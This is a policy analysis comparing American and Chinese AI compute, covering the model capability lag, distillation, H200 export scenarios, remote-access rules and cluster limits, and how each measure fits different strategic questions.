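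A new model also compares best with its rivals on the day it comes out. Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points on that index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. Part of that gap comes from changes Artificial Analysis made to its method in the meantime.

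Measuring a gap in months can also give a different result from measuring it in points. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been four months behind closed ones in 2026, but eight points lower on the ECI. At 14 points a year, gaining eight points would take almost seven months. Both figures can be right because progress comes in jumps. A new open model might match a closed one from four months ago just after a much better closed one has appeared. This comparison is between open and closed models, not countries, although the leading open models have mostly been Chinese.

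In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian points out that evaluations over the past year have consistently put Chinese models behind. Policymakers still often describe China as catching up. Qian thinks people confuse the capability gap with other supposed Chinese advantages, many of which have little to do with building the best models.

### What Chinese developers trained on

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known case of a strong model from a small cluster. DeepSeek trained it in late 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. Epoch puts the training compute at 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which would have taken the cluster about 55 days at 35 per cent utilisation. Colossus 1 had about 50 times as many chips. The updated V3 of March 2025 scored about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini, which was only six months older. The 2,048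 chips were enough for the final run, but DeepSeek would have needed more compute for the experiments that preceded it.

V3's use of Nvidia chips was typical. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90 per cent of them on Western hardware.

Much less is public about the strongest Chinese models of 2026. Moonshot hasn't said where it trained Kimi K3 or on what chips. Cunningham thinks that Moonshot and DeepSeek still reserve Nvidia hardware for their most important training runs. Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese developers rely largely on Nvidia chips abroad for frontier training, but their evidence comes from conversations at a conference and doesn't show where any particular model was trained.

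Meituan's LongCat-2.0 is the clearest case of a large model trained on Chinese chips. Cunningham says outside tests put it near Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. No Chinese model near the top of the rankings has an equally well-documented training run on Chinese chips.

### Why is the lag so short?

Epoch's estimates imply that GPT-5 took about 16 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2 Thinking, and Grok 4 about 120 times as much. Yet K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, scored slightly higher than the best American model of eight months earlier. Four explanations are plausible, and they can all be partly true.

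The simplest explanation is that Chinese developers use their compute well. Moonshot's K2 Thinking took about an eighth of the computation of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was released eight and a half months later and scored three points higher. If better methods cut the computation needed for a given result threefold each year, as Epoch estimates, general progress over that period would account for a factor of about 2.2. That leaves a factor of at least 3.6 to explain. Moonshot may have had better methods than the industry average, or it may have relied more on training after the initial stage. DeepSeek reports that further training put its July 2026 update to V4-Flash ahead of the larger V4-Pro preview on several coding and agent tests, with no change to V4-Flash's design or size.

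A developer that is behind also has an easier task, because it can see which ideas worked. American developers can learn from Chinese papers and open models too, so a difference in methods is unlikely to last.

A second explanation is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress comes from capabilities extracted from American models. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of distilling aggressively. Several leading Chinese companies deny it. American developers have a commercial interest in making the accusation, but Anthropic says it has repeatedly traced distillation to Chinese companies, so some has probably happened. Nobody has shown how many months distillation saves. scaling01 noticed that Chinese models have improved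 faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about August to October 2025, but didn't consider this good evidence of when distillation began.

Distillation would also make the compute comparison misleading. Epoch asks whether a small model's training compute should include the compute behind a larger model that wrote some of its training text. If it should, a Chinese model trained partly on text written by Claude took more compute than its own training run used, and some of that computation happened in American data centres.

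The third explanation is that Chinese developers also rent clusters abroad. There is now some evidence of how much these clusters matter. The US Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese customers, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Tom's Hardware, which relays these reports, suggests that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. But Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation at about the same time, so if the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

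Finally, the lag may be longer than general benchmarks show. Even Kimi K3 trailed American models by a wide margin in tests of hacking ability. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a test of writing software exploits, K3 did not gain full control of its target in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in about 20 of them. K3's developer published results on 35 benchmarks, none of them about cybersecurity.

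American companies also hold back some models. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. If Chinese companies release their models sooner after training, comparing release dates makes the lag look shorter than it is.

Rented compute and efficient methods together seem enough to explain a lag of six to eight months. Distillation has probably shortened it further. The estimates of one or two months seem to result from favourable benchmarks.

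### Which measure fits best?

Among four American developers at the end of 2025, total computing capacity matched model scores more closely than the size of the largest site did. The scores are for each developer's best model in Epoch's data, and the capacity figures for fleets and sites are Epoch's estimates from the same month.

| Developer | Best model | ECI | Fleet, H100e | Largest site used, H100e |
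|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 1,583,000 | 210,000 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 1,743,000 | At most 370,000 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 149.9 | 1,190,000 | 470,000 |
| SpaceXAI | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 615,000 | 280,000 |

The ranking by fleet matches the ranking by score, except that Google and OpenAI swap places, and the estimates for those two are too close to rank. The ranking by largest site is quite different. Google had the highest score even though its largest site was the smallest of the four, but it may have been able to train across several sites.

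Four companies are a small sample, and including Meta would weaken the pattern. Meta's fleet was larger than SpaceXAI's, but Epoch says Meta's biggest model, Llama 4 Behemoth, didn't clearly beat its competitors' best models. Good models could also lead to larger fleets, since they attract customers and investors who pay for more chips.

The largest cluster probably mattered less because most final runs needed far less compute than it could provide. Kimi K3's pre-training would take about a week at VNET's site in Ulanqab at 35 per cent utilisation, or about two weeks at 15 per cent. Moonshot may not have access to a site that size, but the run would fit on a much smaller one. GPT-5 would have taken about two weeks on 150,000 H100e, the size of one site OpenAI was already using in early 2025. xAI's runs were the exception. For the other developers, experiments and reinforcement learning probably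 needed more compute than the final run, and much of that work can be spread over several sites.

Total compute fits the stable lag between the two countries' models somewhat better than the size of the largest site does. The ratio of largest sites rose from about four at the end of 2025 to twelve in late November 2026 with no matching change in the lag, while the ratio of total compute seems to have stayed near seven. This is weak evidence, because sites that opened in mid-2026 may not yet have affected released models, and Chinese developers do some of their training abroad.

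The record can't show that large clusters are unimportant, because all the leading American developers had access to sites with tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and how they would have done without them is unknown. The next models may also need more computation. scaling01 mentions rumours that Mythos has about 10 trillion parameters and that several American developers are working on models of that size. If such a model had the same proportion of active parameters as Kimi K3 and trained on 35 trillion tokens, it would need about 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or three weeks at Ulanqab. If it used ten times as much computation, because of more text, more active parameters or longer reinforcement learning, training would take seven months there and less than three weeks at Colossus 2, so cluster size would matter much more than it has so far.

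Fleet size is also a poor guide to how far ahead a developer will be. In mid-2025, OpenAI's fleet was roughly 30 to 50 times the size of the one Z.ai could have rented with its compute budget. A year later, Z.ai released a model that matched OpenAI's best from six months earlier.

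## Which measure fits which strategic question?

Total national compute is the better measure for most questions a government might ask, such as how much AI work its economy and armed forces could do. The size of the largest cluster mainly determines who can finish a very large training run first. A developer's total compute has so far been a better guide to its chances of building the best model than the size of its largest site.

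| Question | Most useful figure | Which chips to count |
|---|---|---|
| Who trains the best model first? | One developer's fleet, or the largest cluster if the final run is very large | All that the developer can use |
| Who can run the most AI workers? | Total compute | All that the country's companies can use |
| Who can run the most AI researchers on one project? | One developer's fleet | All that the developer can use |
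| Who gains most economically? | Total compute, as an upper limit | All that the country's companies can use |
| Who can supply military users? | Total compute | Those inside the country |
| Who could catch up fastest? | New chips per year, and sites with enough power | Those the country can make or import |

### Training the best model first

No analyst discussed here argues that the largest cluster is the best measure for every purpose. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* comes closest, arguing that the quality and concentration of a country's best chips matter far more than total compute for having the most powerful model. It accepts, however, that total compute matters for spreading AI through an economy.

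ChinaTalk illustrates this with two imaginary countries that have 2 million H100e each. One has about 300,000 of the newest chips in a handful of purpose-built data centres. The other has 7 million chips, nearly all weaker, and its 50,000 newest are spread across several clusters. ChinaTalk concludes that only the first country can train the next generation of models. But the second country has worse chips as well as smaller clusters, so the example doesn't show how much concentration matters by itself.

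*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also judges export controls by the chips that one advanced model needs. It says GPT-4 took about 25,000 GPUs to train and cites forecasts that the number could reach millions by 2030. Most final training runs so far have needed much less compute than the largest sites can provide, but if runs grow as forecast, the largest cluster will become a more important measure.

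Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued in an April 2026 podcast that China already has enough compute. According to FinanceFeeds' *NVIDIA CEO Says China Possesses Sufficient Computing Power To Develop Mythos-Style AI*, he said that Anthropic had trained Claude Mythos on "fairly mundane capacity" of a type "abundantly available in China", and that China makes 60 per cent of the world's mainstream chips. TechRadar's *'They have ghost cities, they have ghost data centers too'* reports his claim that much of China's "enormous" compute is unused. He asked why China couldn't simply connect four or ten times as many chips, since its energy is "free".

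The 60 per cent figure is irrelevant to AI because it covers the chips in cars and washing machines. ChinaTalk calculates that one Nvidia B200 does as much arithmetic as about 20,000 typical car microcontrollers, so a country would need two billion such microcontrollers to match 100,000 B200s. Connecting more of China's AI chips is a more serious proposal. Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang's Judgment* defends Huang by arguing that ChinaTalk underrates what Huawei can achieve with better networks, shared memory and software. However, a single developer would first have to obtain the chips, as Blablová and Rahman pointed out in July 2025 in reply to an earlier claim by Huang that China was "very, very close".

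Huang may still be right that China has enough compute for one such model. If the rumours about Mythos's size are roughly correct, its pre-training might take only three weeks at VNET's site in Ulanqab. Anthropic hasn't published the size, so outsiders can't check. Huang also wanted to sell chips to China, which gave him a commercial reason to say that export controls don't work. Zvi's blog post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* lists several contradictions in his case. For example, Huang said that selling Nvidia chips would not affect China's access to compute, but also that the sales would decide whether Chinese developers kept using Nvidia's software.

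Whether China can train a particular model depends on how much computation the model needs and how much a single Chinese developer can perform. That can't be determined from a ratio of seven or twelve to one, which is more useful for predicting which country will finish first when both attempt a model too large for the smaller cluster to train quickly.

### AI workers

Lennart Heim agrees with Huang that China can train competitive models but draws a different conclusion. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he compares chips to factory equipment. A company with few production lines can still make one flagship product, but it can't make many products or supply a large market. Heim therefore thinks a shortage of compute limits how many leading developers China can support, how many models they can train at once and how many people can use them.

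Heim asks readers to think of AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends directly on a country's compute. A simple formula shows how:

$$\text{AI workers} = \frac{\text{H100e} \times 10^{15} \times \text{utilisation}}{2N \times \text{tokens per second per worker}}$$

If the model has 50 billion active parameters, the chips achieve 10 per cent of their 16-bit speed and each AI worker produces 50 tokens a second, each H100e can run 20 workers. If both countries used half of their September 2026 compute this way, the United States would have about 230 million workers and China about 32 million. These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, but the ratio between them is the ratio of the two countries' total compute.

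Heim wrote that the United States had roughly ten times as much compute as China, but his chart shows 77 per cent for the United States and 12 per cent for China, a ratio of 6.4.

More efficient models could narrow the gap in workers further. If Chinese models did the same work with half the arithmetic, the American lead would fall from about sevenfold to under fourfold. Kyle Chan told the US House committee on competition with China in written testimony that Chinese developers are concentrating on efficiency, partly because they lack compute. Chips suited to inference, such as the H20, could also narrow the gap. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* warned that controls designed to slow training did much less to limit inference.

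The strongest objection to counting workers is that they differ in ability. A country with the better model may be able to automate jobs that its rival can't automate with any number of chips. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones in 2025, which would have weakened this objection, but they are still about half a year behind on most tests.

AI systems that do AI research are a special case because they need chips for their experiments as well as to run. Each company also runs its own. The compute of five rival developers counts towards a country's total, but none of them can use all of it for one project. Comparing the largest chip fleets available to single developers therefore better shows who can use the most AI researchers to develop one model.

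### Economic gains and military use

Developers that lack compute have to turn customers away. Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* reports that Z.ai limited new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 per cent of the earlier daily number because demand had overwhelmed its servers. More chips at any of its sites could have helped, whatever the size of its largest cluster.

But a country can have plenty of chips and gain little if its companies don't use AI well. Chan says China is focusing on getting companies to adopt AI and on using it in the physical world. Chinese developers also release many open-weight models, which foreigners can run on their own chips. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models, were Chinese in April 2026. Chinese developers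 can therefore gain users abroad without the chips to serve them, although they may earn less from those users.

Chinese planners mostly use national totals, which make sense if the aim is to supply computing as a utility. According to Hanso, they call computing power a "key productive force" and compare it to water in the agricultural age and electricity in the industrial age. East Data, West Computing is the fourth of China's national transfer projects, after those for water, electricity and gas. A 2021 plan set a target of 200 EFLOPS nationwide, and the later target for 2025 was 300 EFLOPS at 32-bit precision. The industry ministry's more recent call for clusters of 100,000 or more cards suggests that officials are also thinking about training large models.

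Military users need chips that will still be available in a crisis. Chips inside the country are the most relevant because a foreign government could cut off rented ones. Hanso mentions that AI increasingly supports complex joint operations on the battlefield and that China's new computing hubs might be used for this. Much of the work would be inference, which can run at many sites. Whether the armed forces have enough compute matters more than the ratio of national totals. If an army needed 50,000 H100e, China could supply it from under 2 per cent of the compute inside its borders, even though the United States has seven times as much.

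### What H200 exports would change

Nvidia's H200 has the same peak speed as the H100, so each one adds about one H100e. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated in December 2025 that if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026, and Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared them equally, each company would receive 750,000. A data centre holding one company's full share would be about three times as large as Colossus 1, which the Council took to be the world's largest.

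That comparison is out of date, because 750,000 H100e is half the late-November 2026 estimate for Colossus 2. Even so, exports on this scale would greatly reduce the American lead. The table adds them to the September 2026 estimate of 3.2 million H100e inside China. It also shows a smaller shipment of 600,000, the number of H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

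| | No further H200s | 600,000 more | 3 million more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute inside China, H100e | 3.2 million | 3.8 million | 6.2 million |
| US lead in total compute | 7.2 to one | 6.1 to one | 3.7 to one |
| Largest possible site in China, H100e | 123,000 | 600,000 | 750,000 |
| US lead in largest site | 12 to one | 2.5 to one | 2 to one |

A shipment of 600,000 chips would raise China's total compute by less than a fifth, but could make its largest site almost five times as large. Increasing the shipment to three million chips would mainly raise the total, because the calculation divides the larger shipment among four companies.

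The site figures are upper limits. A data centre with 600,000 H200s would need almost 900 MW of IT power, four times what VNET's site has, and one with 750,000 would need about 1.1 GW. Companies might also use many of the chips to serve customers from smaller sites, though the Council thinks they would use the new chips mainly for training.

Exports could also reduce the American total. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that if the supply of fast memory is fixed, making 100,000 H200s delays about 75,000 B200s, which together have 1.7 times the computing power. Making 2 million H200s beyond the roughly 950,000 Nvidia had in stock in March could have delayed about 3.5 million H100e for American customers, and the American lead in total compute would have fallen to about three to one.

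### What happened to the H200s

Actual sales have been far smaller. President Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell H200s to China, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering applications case by case. The new rules capped the number of chips a company could ship to China and Macau at half the number it shipped to US customers. IFP estimated that this would allow between 787,000 and 1 million H200s, with about four times as much computing power as China could manufacture that year. Epoch later estimated Huawei's output at 880,000 H100e, which would make the same chips equal to only about one year of Huawei's production.

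The Chinese government also held up the trade because it wants its technology companies to use domestic chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites reports that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 H200s each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October. At the reported price of $27,000 each, that would be at most about 90,000 H200s. Nvidia then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

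If the Chinese government let in the chips in Hong Kong, the country would gain as much computing power as Huawei is expected to produce in about eight months. Whether the chips also produced a giant cluster would depend on who bought them and whether that company had a site with enough power. China could therefore catch up much faster in the size of its largest cluster than in its total computing power.

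Without such imports, China must rely on its own factories to catch up in total compute. IFP estimated that unrestricted H200 sales would have cut the American lead in compute added during 2026 from 21–49 times to 1.2–6.7 times. The ranges are wide because they depend on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopt the 4-bit arithmetic that newer American chips support.

### Controls on chips

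Limits on chip sales slow the growth of China's total compute but don't control how its companies arrange the chips they have. In December 2025, for example, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, suggested capping China's total AI compute at 10 per cent of American capacity. Counted by location, that would have been about 2.3 million H100e in September 2026, less than China already had. But the cap would have allowed China to put all 2.3 million in a single site, which would be over one and a half times as large as Colossus 2.

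Moolenaar's later bill, the SCALE Act, would instead limit the quality of each chip. According to ChinaTalk, it would allow exports of chips up to 110 per cent as good as the best chips China can make at scale. If the benchmark is the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C, the limit would be about 0.84 H100e per chip, which would rule out the H200. China could still buy any number of chips within the limit, so its total compute could grow quickly, but large clusters would need more chips and more networking for the same computing power.

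Heim thinks controls on chip quality could become more effective as clusters grow. He estimates that matching 100,000 B200s might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, which would use more electricity and be harder to connect. Asia Society argues that denying China compute hasn't preserved the American lead in models, and puts China's lag at two to three months. That is shorter than most estimates, and Heim would not expect controls to prevent China from training a few good models anyway.

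### Controls on cloud access

In November 2026, the US government tightened the rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says the aim is to make it harder for companies from China and certain other countries to train advanced models on American chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives such companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule took effect on 19 November, and data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

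TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the limit is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 758 \text{ H100s}$$

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives nearly the same figure. At 35 per cent utilisation, 758 H100s could train a model like DeepSeek-V3 in about five months, but a run the size of Grok 4's would take 60 years.

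The rule effectively limits cluster size because it applies to each data centre or group of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Counting linked sites together makes it harder to get round the limit by training one model across several small data centres. But a Chinese company could still serve customers by renting a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites.

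In practice the limit is low enough to affect total compute as well. Chinese companies would need about 1,350 unconnected data centres, each just under the limit, to replace the million or so H100e that ChinaTalk thinks they rent abroad. If they lost all of that rented compute, the compute they use would fall by about a third, and the American lead in compute used would rise from at most six to one to at most ten to one. The ratio of compute located in each country would stay the same, and so would the largest site in China. The largest site available to Chinese developers could become much smaller if they currently use the campus at Nusajaya in Malaysia.

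The rule's effect will depend partly on the courts. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau had previously told companies that providing computing capacity was outside its export rules. The Bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had this power. The Bureau now says a 2023 rule already banned such rentals, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

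Enforcement will be difficult too. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. A data-centre operator would have to make sure that a customer who rents chips for recommendations doesn't use them to train language models.

### Cluster limits in agreements

A government could also limit clusters directly, by domestic law or international agreement. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report any AI training cluster that could do 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, about 50,000 H100e at 8-bit speed. It counted only machines in a single data centre with network links of more than 100 Gb/s, so a company could have stayed below the threshold by splitting its chips between sites. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

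The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California, proposed a much stricter international agreement in 2025. The agreement would require any cluster of more than 16 H100e to be in a declared facility open to monitoring. The institute wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, so it wants to keep track of almost all the chips that could contribute to it.

The level of the threshold determines how inspectors can check compliance. A cluster of 50,000 H100s needs about 74 MW of IT power, and its cooling equipment is visible from space. Sixteen H100s need about 24 kW and would fit in an ordinary building, where satellites could not find them. Inspectors would instead need records of who bought each chip and where it went. The wide range of estimates for smuggled chips shows how incomplete such records are today.

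Even for big sites, satellites measure power much better than computing speed. An agreement that limited each site to 100,000 H100e would allow Alibaba's Zhangbei site if it holds H20s, as Epoch AI assumes, but not if it holds B300s. The agreement would therefore need inspectors inside the buildings or a limit based on electricity.

Multi-site training is harder to regulate. A site limit would do little to prevent a company with fast private fibre from training a model across ten sites, so the agreement would have to count linked sites together, as the new American rule does. But sites that merge their results only periodically need just a few Gb/s between them, which a data centre may already have for ordinary work. The connection would then be poor evidence of joint training, and inspectors would have to examine what the chips were doing.

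A limit of 500,000 H100e per cluster would force the United States to divide or shrink at least five sites, while no known site in China would have to change. The American lead in largest sites would fall from 12:1 to 4:1, but its lead in total compute would stay at 7:1. American negotiators who care most about AI workers could accept such a limit fairly easily, but those who think the next very large training run will be decisive would be giving up a great deal.

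### Large sites as targets

Chips concentrated in one place are easier to attack as well as to inspect. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested that states could threaten to sabotage a rival's AI projects to deter it from seeking control of the world through AI. The methods they discussed range from cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centres.

If the United States lost its largest site, its total compute would fall by about 6 per cent. Its largest remaining site, Stargate Abilene, is 31 per cent smaller than the one it would lose. If China lost its largest site, which belongs to VNET, its total compute would fall by about 4 per cent, and its largest remaining site is a third smaller. In both countries, an attack on one site would reduce the largest possible training run much more than the number of AI workers.

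The damage to an individual developer could be worse. SpaceXAI had nearly half of its compute at Colossus 2 at the end of 2025, while OpenAI's was more spread out. Spreading chips out protects a developer against attacks, fires and power cuts, but it means paying for more links and guards. Hundreds of small Chinese data centres would be hard to disable one by one, although many are in a few hub regions and may depend on the same power lines.

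### Choosing between two licences

The two measures can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose American officials must choose between two licences for H200 sales to China. Licence A allows 600,000 chips, spread over 20 new sites with no more than 30,000 at each. Licence B allows 200,000 chips but lets one company put them all in one place.

| | Licence A | Licence B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute inside China, H100e | 3.8 million | 3.4 million |
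| US lead in total compute | 6.1 to one | 6.8 to one |
| Largest site in China, H100e | 123,000 | 200,000 |
| US lead in largest site | 12 to one | 7.4 to one |

An official who wants to limit the number of AI workers in China should choose B, because it adds a third as many chips as A. An official who wants to delay a very large Chinese training run should choose A, because A leaves the largest site unchanged.

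The argument for licence A depends on the chips staying where they are. If their owners later moved them all to one campus, China would have a site three times as large as under B, and a higher total. The campus would first need nearly 900 MW of IT power, which might take a year or two to build. Connecting the 20 sites for periodic merging could be quicker, though it might produce a slightly worse model. A therefore makes sense only if American officials can check both where the chips are and how their owners use them, or if they care mainly about the next year or so. Otherwise B is safer, because China would have fewer chips to combine later.
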